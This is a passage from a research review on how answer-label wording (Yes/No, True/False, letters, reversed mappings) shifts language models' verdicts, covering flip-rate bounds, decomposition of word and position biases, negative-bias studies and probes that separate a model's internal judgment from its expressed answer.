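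*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced "correct" and "incorrect" with "true" and "false" in its instructions and concluded that minimal changes to a prompt can skew the results. However, the models answered by choosing a numbered option, so the replaced words described the options but were not the answers.

### No flip rates for the latest models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report a flip rate between Yes/No and True/False for any of that year's leading models. Some studies collected nearly all the data needed to calculate one. Armstrong, for example, used both label sets in both printed orders, but paired Yes/No only with questions and True/False only with statements, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from the effect of the sentence type.

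*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* reports the closest test on a large group of recent models. It replaced Yes and No with letters for 102 models and varied which letter stood for which answer. With Yes/No, 49 of the models clearly agreed less often after "right?" than after a neutral question, and 48 of those still agreed less often with the letters. But the average effect across all 102 models grew from −7.1 to −11.2 points. The letters probably caused some of that increase, because an earlier repeat of the Yes/No test on 91 models moved the average only from −7.2 to −7.5. The test didn't include True/False, and these results don't show how many individual answers flipped.

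### Why the results differ

Song and colleagues' 27-point drop and Jang and colleagues' nearly equal AUROCs may be compatible. If GPT-3.5's drop came entirely from a pull towards No, its AUROC would have been the same with both label sets, about 0.96 under the usual bell-curve assumption. The open models could also have a strong pull towards No that doesn't affect their AUROCs.

Accuracy also leaves the flip rate uncertain, but it does set limits. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the propositions under one label set and $b$ under the other, the flip rate $F$ must satisfy

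$$|a-b| \le F \le \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b)$$

GPT-3.5 accepted 227 of the 300 right answers with the True/False question and 147 with the Yes/No question, so at least 80 verdicts changed. If as many as possible had changed, there would have been 226 flips. The same calculation gives the limits for the other comparisons, counting every incorrect reply as a rejection:

| Comparison of Yes/No with True/False | Lowest possible flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
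|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question | 26.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5, statement | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-3.5, question, solve first | 0.3% | 39.7% |
| GPT-3.5, statement, solve first | 5.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cause and effect | 13.8% | 51.3% |

The true rates are probably nearer the lower limits, since the upper limits assume that the two sets of verdicts disagree as often as possible. But even on the solve-first questions, where the accuracies were 80.33% and 80.00%, many flips could have cancelled out. Neither study gives a repeat-run baseline, but random variation alone is very unlikely to explain the 80 extra rejections for the question prompt, because random flips would not tend to go the same way.

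*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gives a real example of hidden flips, although it changed the labels of answer options rather than comparing Yes/No with True/False. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after the change, but 11 of its answers were different: five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so changing the labels changed seven more than repetition alone, a difference of 14 percentage points. With only 50 questions, even that difference could be partly chance.

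The balance of right and wrong propositions also affects the size, and sometimes the direction, of the measured difference. With the True/False question prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma in Song and colleagues' study accepted 98.33% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A bias towards No could have raised this model's accuracy on a balanced set by helping it reject wrong answers, while lowering its score on the right answers alone.

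The effect of the wording can also vary a lot between tasks. Song and colleagues also used 300 short puzzles about people moving objects around, with questions such as "Where was the milk before the bedroom?" For right answers to these puzzles, GPT-3.5's True/False accuracy was 16.33% with the question prompt and 67.00% with the statement prompt. On the maths problems, the same change of prompt changed accuracy by only 1.33 percentage points.

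A bias towards rejecting answers doesn't fully explain the result on the puzzles. GPT-3.5's written reasoning was correct in 48.67% of cases with the question prompt and 77.67% with the statement prompt, so the choice of prompt also affected how well it solved them. The answer words might have a similar effect on some tasks. Song and colleagues didn't check the reasoning under Yes/No or try Yes/No on the puzzles.

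Models also differ in how much a new label set changes their ranking of individual items, so a result from one model may not hold for another. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) had ten models rate possible next steps in a conversation, first with Yes, No and Uncertain, and then with Valuable, Not valuable and Uncertain. The average correlation between the "Yes" and "Valuable" rankings was above 0.70 in nine models, including five above 0.88, and 0.459 in the tenth. "Valuable" is more specific than "Yes", so part of the change may come from its meaning.

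Today's leading models are much better at school maths than GPT-3.5 and can usually work through a problem before answering, so they are unlikely to show a 27-point drop on the same problems. Harder questions, or systems that require an immediate one-word answer, could still produce large differences. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found extreme leanings towards Yes or No even in current models, including some that reason before they answer.

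## Separating the effects of word, order and verdict

GPT-3.5 rejected far more of the correct maths answers with "Yes or No" than with "True or False". Repeating the "Yes or No" prompt can't show whether the model favoured the word "no", the option printed last, or rejection itself. Separating these explanations requires other versions of the question, in which "no" isn't always the last option or the rejecting answer.

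Haonan Huang wrote such versions of 20 moral dilemmas for *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Each dilemma has one option that breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and another that follows the rule. Huang tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

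### Reversing the question and the printed order

Each model was asked "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" about the same rule-breaking action, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If it treats the two as opposites, its rates of answering "yes" to them should add up to 100%. The departure from that total is

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{oppose}) - 1$$

which is −1 if the model always answers "no" and +1 if it always answers "yes". The model's opinion of the action has no effect on $d$, since it raises one rate as much as it lowers the other.

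A negative $d$ could still come from the word "no" or from its place in the prompt. Huang therefore asked both questions with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first, and split the result into two terms:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

A preference for a word has the same sign in both orders, so it remains in the average. A preference for the first or last option changes sign when the order changes, so it cancels out of the average and appears in the difference. The two terms add up to $d_{\text{yes first}}$, the result of an ordinary test that always prints "yes" first.

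Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking (the reasoning that a model writes before it answers) had the largest $d$ of all 23 configurations. Its average rates of answering "yes" follow from the components that Huang reports:

| | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Do you oppose? | 6.9% | 37.7% |
| Total | 9.2% | 51.6% |
| $d$ | −0.91 | −0.48 |

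The average of −0.91 and −0.48 gives a word term of −0.70, and half their difference gives a position term of −0.21. So the model strongly favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, the option printed last. An ordinary test would have combined the two effects into one figure, −0.91.

The 95% intervals (−0.78 to −0.60 for the word and −0.27 to −0.15 for the position) understate the uncertainty in the split. Only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four replies were complete. Huang's software could read more than 98% of the replies to "oppose" when "yes" came first, but only 56% when "no" came first. If the unreadable replies favored one answer, both terms would change.

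Neutrality is unlikely to explain much of Sonnet 4.5's result. Someone who feels torn might neither approve nor oppose, and could then consistently answer "no" to both questions. But when Huang let the models answer in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of their replies. Huang also replaced the approve/oppose pair with two positively worded questions, one about each course. Rejecting both makes less sense because they are alternatives, yet Sonnet 4.5's word term grew from −0.70 to −0.85.

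### Replacing the words with neutral labels

The word term still mixes the word "yes" with the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always accepts what the question asks. To separate them, Huang had the models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. There were eight versions, which varied the verb, the letter that stood for yes, and the option that came first. If $\bar{P}$ is the average share of replies that meant yes across all eight, then

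$$\text{verdict attachment} = 2\bar{P} - 1$$

A preference for the letter A cancels out because A means yes in half of the versions. Preferences for a position or a course of action cancel in the same way, so only a preference for the affirmative answer remains.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the largest verdict attachment, +0.42. When it answered with letters, it gave the affirmative answer to about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. With "yes" and "no", the rates were about 41% and 56%, which sum to 97%, so its word term was only −0.03. A test that reversed both the question and the printed order would have detected almost no problem with this model.

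Here are some of the other configurations. A positive word term means a pull towards "yes", and a positive position term means a pull towards the first option. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model and reasoning setting | $d$ with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment with A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
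| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The word term pulled answers towards "no" in 13 of the 23 configurations and towards "yes" in 4, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. In the other 6, the interval included zero. These intervals are based on only 18 dilemmas and aren't corrected for the number of effects tested. When Huang made that correction and ignored effects smaller than 0.05, 20 of the configurations still had at least one bias.

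Verdict attachment is harder to interpret than the other terms. Huang argues that it can be hidden in ordinary yes/no answers. For Luna, that would require a preference for the word "no" of about −0.45, just enough to cancel the preference for the affirmative verdict. Huang's tests with other labels show little sign of such a preference. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", and each took turns standing for yes, Luna favoured "I do" by 0.29. It showed almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02). Luna may therefore favour the affirmative only when it has to translate its answer into a label. The letter prompts also didn't remove the words completely, because they used "yes" and "no" to explain the letters.

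The effect also depends on how the question is phrased. With the two positively worded questions, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval around the lower figure included zero. Its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. Huang therefore limits the +0.42 to the approve/oppose version. In Sonnet 5 without thinking, verdict attachment changed with the labels, from +0.26 with A/B and +0.25 with 1/2 to +0.06 with the Chinese words and about −0.1 with plus and minus signs. A preference for the verdict alone should not depend so much on the labels. Luna's verdict attachment was steadier, at +0.36 to +0.42 with these four pairs, though it was +0.20 with "I do" and "I do not".

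### True/False among the other label pairs

Huang tried thirteen label pairs, including numerals, symbols and yes/no words in several languages. True/False was one of them, but it wasn't among the five pairs for which Huang tested every combination of verb, label mapping and printed order. Huang therefore has no estimate of verdict attachment for True/False, and reports its label effect only in a graph, without a number. Huang used each pair with both the normal and reversed label mappings, but didn't measure the missing flip rate between Yes/No and True/False for current models.

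Label preferences were generally stronger when the labels were closer to real yes/no words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without thinking had a pull of 0.05 towards "2" over "1", but 0.39 towards "I do not" over "I do". Opus 5 without thinking showed the opposite pattern, with a pull of 0.32 towards "B" over "A" and practically none between "I do" and "I do not". So it is unsafe to guess a model's preference between True and False from its behaviour with other labels.

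### Why flips cluster on undecided questions

The size of $d$ depends on the dilemmas as well as the model, because a small push rarely changes a firm opinion. To measure how firm each opinion was, Huang had the models rate both courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 versions. The difference between the average ratings, $\theta$, runs from −1 (firmly for following the rule) to +1 (firmly for breaking it), with 0 as a tie. Huang then fitted

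$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $p_+$ is the probability of choosing the rule-breaking course when that takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when it takes a "no". The first parameter, $m$, measures how far the answer word shifts the model along its own scale of opinion. The second, $s$, measures how gradually its choice changes as its opinion changes. A model with a small $s$ switches abruptly from one course to the other near the tie.

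The log-odds of choosing the rule-breaking course are $(\theta + m)/s$ in one case and $(\theta - m)/s$ in the other. They differ by $2m/s$, whatever the dilemma. For Opus 5 without thinking, $m$ is −0.229 and $s$ is 0.218, so needing a "yes" rather than a "no" lowers the log-odds by 2.1. The fit then predicts these probabilities for three of the dilemmas:

| Dilemma | Opinion $\theta$ | Chooses rule-breaking when that takes "yes" | Chooses it when that takes "no" | Difference |
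|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | −0.89 | 0.6% | 4.6% | 4 points |
| Tax | +0.02 | 28% | 76% | 48 points |
| Tyrannicide | +0.59 | 84% | 98% | 14 points |

The same shift in log-odds changes the answer far more often in the dilemma where the model is nearly undecided, as in the Kilimanjaro example.

A small $d$ can therefore mean that a model is hard to influence or that the questions were easy for it to decide. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a large push would probably have shown, but its word term was only +0.01. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three. Its word term was −0.06, compared with −0.40 for Haiku 4.5 without thinking, yet the fit gives them similar values of $m/s$ (−1.19 for Gemini and −1.11 for Haiku). Gemini's value is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.49 to almost zero, because it depends mostly on those three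 dilemmas.

Huang tested the fit by predicting how Haiku would answer ten new dilemmas. The predicted word term was −0.44, and the observed term was −0.49. The predicted position term was −0.37, and the observed term was −0.32, so reusing the old average of −0.33 would have been more accurate. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Haiku was fairly close to a tie on all ten, which may have left too little variation to predict. The test supports using the fit to describe averages, but not to predict which answers will flip.

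Two models with the same shift in log-odds between Yes/No and True/False can have very different flip rates if the questions are easier for one of them.

### Is there a general pull towards "no"?

People in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun tested whether language models do too, using five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and legal texts in English, German and Polish. In English, all five models gave more negative answers to yes/no questions than to questions with a neutral choice such as "Valid" or "Void". Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

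The claim that the meaning of "no" makes no difference depends on a mismatched comparison. "No" in reply to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, so the matching answer to the neutral question is "Valid". Braun instead compared the number of "no" replies with the number of neutral answers like "Void". The table below matches the answers by meaning, using Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions. It shows how often each model accepted the first option, such as "Valid".

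| Model | Neutral choice | Yes/no question | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% | +26 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% | +20 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% | +28 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% | +30 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% | −2 points |

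All five models accepted the first option less often after "Do you disagree?" than in the neutral version. Rejecting the option meant answering "yes", so a fixed preference for "no" can't explain the results. The last column is equivalent to Huang's $d$, with "agree" and "disagree" in place of "approve" and "oppose". It shows a pull towards "yes" in four models and almost none in GPT-4o. The same calculation gives a pull towards "yes" in all five models in Polish (+0.07 to +0.62), while the German results range from −0.15 to +0.34.

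The neutral choice may also have been biased, because Braun's mostly fixed order put the option that later became "yes" first. If the models favoured the first option, they would choose it more often in the neutral format than in a yes/no question, even without a bias against the word "yes". Braun's results are good evidence that the format changes the answer, but they don't establish a preference for the word "no".

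Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a pull towards "no", using questions with known answers. They compared yes/no questions with a choice between two statements that expressed the same alternatives. For each format, they subtracted the accuracy on true propositions from the accuracy on false ones, which gives $\Delta$. Their negative bias score is

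$$\text{NBS} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{choice}}}{2}$$

If true and false propositions count equally, the score is the difference between the two formats' rejection rates. A model that rejects 65% of the propositions with yes/no and 55% with the choice of statements scores 0.10.

Song, Yu and Yoon tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven question collections. They first sorted the questions by whether each model knew the right answer, believed a wrong one or didn't know. For the yes/no collections, each model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". The researchers put the options in three orders and kept only the questions each model answered consistently.

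The tendency to answer "no" was strongest on questions outside the models' knowledge, where the score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and collection. Giving the models a relevant text reduced this tendency. When "Unanswerable" was allowed as a reply, a larger share of "no" answers than of "yes" answers changed to it. Among the true propositions outside Qwen2.5-7B's knowledge, 94% of its "no" answers changed to "Unanswerable", compared with 30% of its "yes" answers. For GPT-4o, the shares were 62% and 34%. This suggests that "no" often stood for "I don't know", although Ling and colleagues found that models also choose such an option on problems they could have solved.

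Song, Yu and Yoon argue that models' bias towards negative answers depends more on the format of the answer than on its meaning. A model may answer "no" to "Is 1+1 equal to 2?" because it is biased towards that word, yet still choose the correct statement from a list. But full statements contain more information than "yes" and "no", so this comparison changes more than the format. A third version is more convincing because it kept the original question and listed the answers as "(A) Yes (B) No". In most cases, this reduced the bias in every model except Mistral-7B. Writing the word "No" therefore seems to be part of the cause, although the letters may introduce biases of their own. Neither comparison included True/False, so we can't tell from them whether models have a similar bias towards "False".

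An earlier explanation, which Sangwon Yu and others proposed in 2024, concerns attention, the mechanism by which a network decides how much weight to give each earlier token. A network has many attention heads, each with its own weights. If a head gives weight $a_Y$ to "Yes" in the instructions and $a_N$ to "No", its *negative attention score* is the sum of

$$(a_Y + a_N)\ln\frac{a_N}{a_Y}$$

over the later positions in the prompt. Weights of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No" contribute 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44, while equal weights contribute nothing. Song, Yu and Yoon found that adding "Unanswerable" lowered the average score in Llama and Qwen and raised it in Mistral, and the negative bias changed in the same directions. With only three models, this is weak evidence that attention to the word "No" causes the bias.

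Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, found that the bias varied across 16 models and proposed a correction. Huang found biases towards both "no" and "yes", which is more consistent with that variation than with a universal preference for "no".

The conflict with Song, Yu and Yoon is partly due to different definitions of an unbiased model. For Huang, an unbiased model answers "yes" as often as "no" across a question and its opposite. For Song, Yu and Yoon, it rejects equally often with yes/no and with a choice of statements. The definition matters for Luna, which rejected about 51% of the time with yes/no and 29% with letters. A score like Song, Yu and Yoon's would give it a negative bias of about 0.23, although its word term is only −0.03.

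All 23 of Huang's configurations gave affirmative answers less often with "yes" and "no" than with A and B, by about 1 to 37 points. With 1 and 2 as the neutral labels, 22 of the 23 showed the same pattern, and the other showed almost no difference. The smallest gaps could easily be chance, and several configurations are versions of the same model. Still, results from two very different sets of questions suggest that models tend to answer more negatively when they have to write "yes" or "no" than when they choose a neutral label. A model can have this tendency and still answer "yes" more often than "no" overall.

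The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Asking models to think step by step usually increased the bias in experiments by Song, Yu and Yoon, whereas reasoning reduced the largest word effects in Huang's. The two studies used different baselines and different models, and many of Huang's models are newer and have built-in reasoning settings.

The subject matter may also explain some of the differences. Huang's dilemmas have no agreed answers, Braun's questions require a reading of legal texts, and those of Song, Yu and Yoon depend largely on facts. Song, Yu and Yoon interpret the strong bias on unknown facts as a shortcut: the model answers "no" because it lacks the knowledge. But a constant shift in log-odds towards "no" would produce a similar result. It would rarely change answers the model is sure of, right or wrong, and often change those it is undecided about, as in Huang's fit. Comparing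 the shift in log-odds on known and unknown questions would help distinguish the two explanations. A constant shift would be the same for both, while a shortcut would produce a larger shift on the unknown ones.

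## What a changed answer shows about understanding

A model that answers Yes to a question and False to its True/False version has contradicted itself. The simplest explanation is that it responds to the prompt's wording rather than its meaning, since someone who understood the question would give the same verdict with either pair of words. The model may also have judged the proposition correctly and then failed to express that judgment. Consistent answers don't prove understanding either, because a model that answers No to every question and False to every statement is also consistent.

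### Do models ignore what prompts mean?

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether language models could tell if one text implied another. They trained the models on 4 to 256 examples with more than 30 instructions, some of which had nothing to do with the task, such as a remark about boiling fish flakes for too long. The models learned just as fast with these irrelevant instructions as with proper ones.

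T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% with no examples when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?" It scored the same with a proper instruction. The texts were all grammatical, so a model that judged their grammar would have scored only 52.7%.

The answer words mattered much more than the instruction. Models learned fastest with yes/no, more slowly with similar pairs such as true/false or agree/disagree, and much more slowly with unrelated words (cat/dog) or reversed ones (no/yes). After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22.2 points higher with yes/no than with no/yes. Models often did better with an irrelevant instruction and yes/no than with a proper instruction and cat/dog.

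We would expect a model that is sensitive to the meaning of the label words to learn slowly when they are reversed, but slow learning with synonyms is harder to reconcile with understanding. These experiments measured how quickly models learned a task as training adjusted their parameters, not whether a chatbot changed its answer. Webson and Pavlick also point out that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, because a person can understand an instruction and still ignore it or find the task too hard.

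Their argument assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people do well too. When a complaint about Middle English grammar replaced the instruction, people still judged whether one text implied the other and got 79% right, while four models got between 67% and 83%. Doing well with an irrelevant instruction is therefore not a sign of misunderstanding.

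When given misleading instructions, people usually did the task described, while most of the models often judged whether one text implied the other. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but not with every prompt. When the instruction was to judge whether two texts had the same meaning, all of GPT-4's answers matched the implication task instead, while none of the people's did.

By 2023, the choice between ordinary answer words also seemed to matter less. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models which word to use for each class in nine classification tasks. Film reviews, for example, could be labelled positive/negative, 1/0 or yes/no, and accuracy hardly depended on which pair the instruction named. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did almost as well with meaningless pairs such as foo/bar. The study didn't test True/False, and a model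 can change its answers to individual items while its accuracy stays similar. Still, a model that can use "foo" and "bar" correctly after one instruction isn't relying only on familiar words.

Reversed words still lowered average accuracy compared with natural pairs, by 11.8 points for ChatGPT and 15.7 for GPT-4. When the instruction swapped the task's own label names, such as "negative" for a positive review, both models did about as well as guessing on average. Two older families, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, scored well below 50% on reversed words. A model that couldn't tell the classes apart would score about 50%, so these models must often have identified the right class and written its usual label instead. Such errors show a failure to follow the label mapping and are weak evidence about whether the model understood the text.

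A prompt can also reverse labels by showing examples with swapped labels, from which the model must infer the new rule. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned to use reversed labels correctly from a few examples. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could learn to use them on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

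The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral sort online posts into illegal promotion and harmless content. With reversed labels, the model did poorly when given fewer than 16 examples, but with 32 or more it did about as well as with the normal labels. A failure after a few examples may therefore show only that the model needs more examples to override a word's usual meaning.

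### Reading the judgment inside the network

If judging and expressing are separate steps, researchers should be able to change one without the other. A network processes text in a series of layers. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) copied internal states at a given layer from a run with one pair of label words into a run with another pair. The pairs included true/false, yes/no and cat/dog. After some transfers, the second run gave the first run's answer using the second run's label words. Other transfers failed, apparently because the first run had not developed its answer far enough by the layer that was copied.

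Jang and colleagues separated judgment from expression in more detail. Their predictor uses the state of the network's final layer just before the model answers to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. This state is a long list of numbers, which they put on a common scale.

They then averaged the states for correct proposed answers and subtracted the average for incorrect ones to get a list of weights, $w$. Multiplying a new state $h$ by these weights and adding up the products gives a score, $w \cdot h$, which should be higher if the proposed answer is correct. On questions not used for fitting, this predictor had an average AUROC of 0.815.

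They chose a simple predictor because more closely fitted ones worked worse with other label sets. One closely fitted predictor had an AUROC of 0.79 with Yes/No labels but only 0.62 when "B" meant correct and "A" meant incorrect. A strongly constrained version scored 0.82 and 0.80 on the same two label sets. The closely fitted version had evidently learned features specific to the Yes/No prompts.

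Without refitting, the simple predictor had the same AUROC, 0.815, on states from True/False prompts. A predictor fitted specifically to True/False reached 0.814. Jang and colleagues also fitted a predictor to the model's own Yes/No verdicts instead of the correct answers. On the True/False states, it predicted which proposed answers the model had accepted under Yes/No with a median AUROC of 0.991.

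The most direct evidence about synonyms is that changing Yes/No to True/False left these models' internal ranking of the individual cases almost unchanged. If a verdict flips anyway, the cause is more likely a different bias towards one of the words, such as some models' bias towards "no", than a new assessment of the proposition. However, a few real changes of judgment are still possible when the rankings are this similar.

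### Removing the effect of the instruction

The same predictor failed when the instruction reversed the meaning of the answers. This can happen even if the model's judgment stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the internal state has just two numbers. The first is 1 if the model judges the proposed answer correct and −1 if it judges the answer incorrect. The second is 1 if the model is about to write Yes and −1 if it is about to write No.

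| Question | State for a correct answer | State for an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proposed answer correct? | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Is the proposed answer incorrect? | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A predictor fitted to the first question subtracts (−1, −1) from (1, 1) and gets the weights (2, 2). On the second question, it gives a correct answer the score 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0, and an incorrect answer also gets 0. The predictor therefore can't separate correct from incorrect answers on the second question, although the first number still contains the judgment.

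Between the two questions, the state changed by (0, −2) for the correct answer and by (0, 2) for the incorrect one. Only the second number changed, so the error came from its weight, and setting that weight to zero fixes it. The new weights, (2, 0), give correct answers a score of 2 and incorrect ones −2 under both questions.

Jang and colleagues did this with real internal states. For each input $i$, they calculated the difference between its states under two instructions, $a$ and $b$:

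$$h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)}$$

The question and proposed answer are the same in both states, so the difference must come from the instruction. They subtracted the average difference and used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the directions in which the remaining differences varied most. There were typically about eight, which together they call the *expression subspace*. If the columns of a matrix $E$ hold these directions, the part of the predictor that lies along them is $EE^\top w$, and removing it leaves

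$$w_{\text{isolated}} = w - EE^\top w$$

They call the resulting score the *isolated judgment*. Finding the expression subspace doesn't require knowing which proposed answers are correct, although fitting the original predictor does.

The differences came from five answer formats with their normal meanings, including Yes/No and True/False, and from plain and negated questions on two other tasks. The researchers left out all the reversed mappings and the negated question about correctness so that they could test fairly on them. The AUROCs below are averages over fourteen combinations of model and question collection. The last column is for a predictor fitted directly to each condition.

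| Condition | Verdict | Isolated judgment | Original predictor | Predictor fitted to the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 0.665 | 0.802 | 0.650 | 0.805 |
| "No" for correct | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| "False" for correct | 0.593 | 0.787 | 0.665 | 0.803 |
| "0" for correct | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.810 |

The isolated judgment stayed close to its Yes/No level of 0.818 even where the verdicts became unreliable. Removing the same number of random directions didn't help the predictor, so the improvement depends on which directions are removed.

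The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When "No" meant correct, the verdicts of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.802, so it followed the reversed mapping quite well. Llama 3.1 reached only 0.479, which is no better than guessing.

The predictor and the verdict also tended to fail in different cases, as results for the negated question on trivia show:

| Model | Verdict | Original predictor | Isolated judgment |
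|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.853 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.432 | 0.684 | 0.835 |

The larger model answered the negated question well, but the original predictor ranked its cases almost in reverse order. The predictor had probably learned in part to recognise that a Yes was coming, like the second number in the invented example. The smaller model gave poor verdicts, but its predictor still worked fairly well. The answer words can therefore make a probe misleading, as they can the verdicts, and a low probe score doesn't prove that the model lacks the judgment.

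The most informative cases are those in which a model contradicted itself between the plain and negated questions. Jang and colleagues took the predictor fitted to the model's own Yes/No verdicts, removed the expression subspace, and applied the predictor to the model's internal states under the negated question. In these cases, it still identified the model's original verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953. The internal states still contained the model's assessment from the plain question, even though its new answer expressed the opposite.

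### Where the disruption begins

The instruction disrupts the predictor only in the later layers. Jang and colleagues fitted a new Yes/No predictor at several depths in the network and tested each one under the other instructions:

| Depth in the network | Yes/No | No means correct | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Three quarters | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
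| Nine tenths | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 |

Halfway through the network, the same predictor works almost equally well whatever the answer words mean. By nine tenths of the way through, it fails under the reversed mapping and the negated question, but the isolated judgment still scores 0.799 and 0.811. This is consistent with the network first evaluating the answer and later preparing the word that expresses it.

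Changing the symbols without reversing their meaning had little effect on the predictor, even when the answers were letters or digits. Three directions found from the negated questions repaired nearly all the damage from reversed mappings. Reversing the meaning of Yes and No therefore seems to disrupt the internal state much as adding a negation does, but replacing Yes/No with True/False does not seem to. Results from reversed mappings are thus a poor basis for explaining flips between synonyms.

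### Does the model use the judgment?

When Jang and colleagues pushed the internal state along the predictor's direction, some verdicts changed too. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points under Yes/No and by 2.7 points when "B" meant correct.

This shows that the original direction influences the answer, but they didn't push along the isolated direction alone. In the final layer, about half of the original direction's squared length lies in the expression subspace, so the effect could come partly or even mainly from preparing the word Yes. The experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the isolated judgment when it answers.

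Recognising hard questions can't fully explain the predictor's performance. In the main experiments, the models assessed their own answers, which are more often wrong on hard questions, so a measure of difficulty would predict correctness without any assessment of the answer. A further test paired each exam question with one correct and one incorrect option, so difficulty couldn't distinguish them. The isolated judgment still reached an AUROC of 0.827 under the negated question and 0.821 when "No" meant correct, compared with 0.574 and 0.538 for the verdicts.

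The experiments covered models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers. They don't show whether today's much larger models work the same way, particularly when they reason at length before answering. An intact judgment may also be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.80, the predictor ranks an incorrect answer above a correct one in about a fifth of comparisons.

This is good evidence that, with reversed mappings and negated questions, a wrong answer can come from a failure to express the right one. A changed answer therefore doesn't show a lack of understanding unless that kind of failure is ruled out, which can't be done from the answers alone.

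### Why consistency doesn't prove understanding

A model that accepts everything, as Villuri and colleagues' small Qwen3 model did with logic questions, can have a flip rate of zero. Reversing the mapping would reveal this, because by always answering Yes the model would then reject every proposition it had accepted before. But a model can also fail that test through habit, so the test is better at detecting a constant answer than at proving a lack of understanding.

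A model may learn the right answer separately for each form of a question. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) examined this in *From Form(s) to Meaning* by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase or translate questions and then answer both versions. Using the model's own rewordings reduces the risk of comparing versions that are equivalent to the researchers but not to the model.

The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same object, Venus, in different ways. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus should give the same facts about it under either name. Likewise, a model that treats two expressions as equivalent should give consistent answers with either one.

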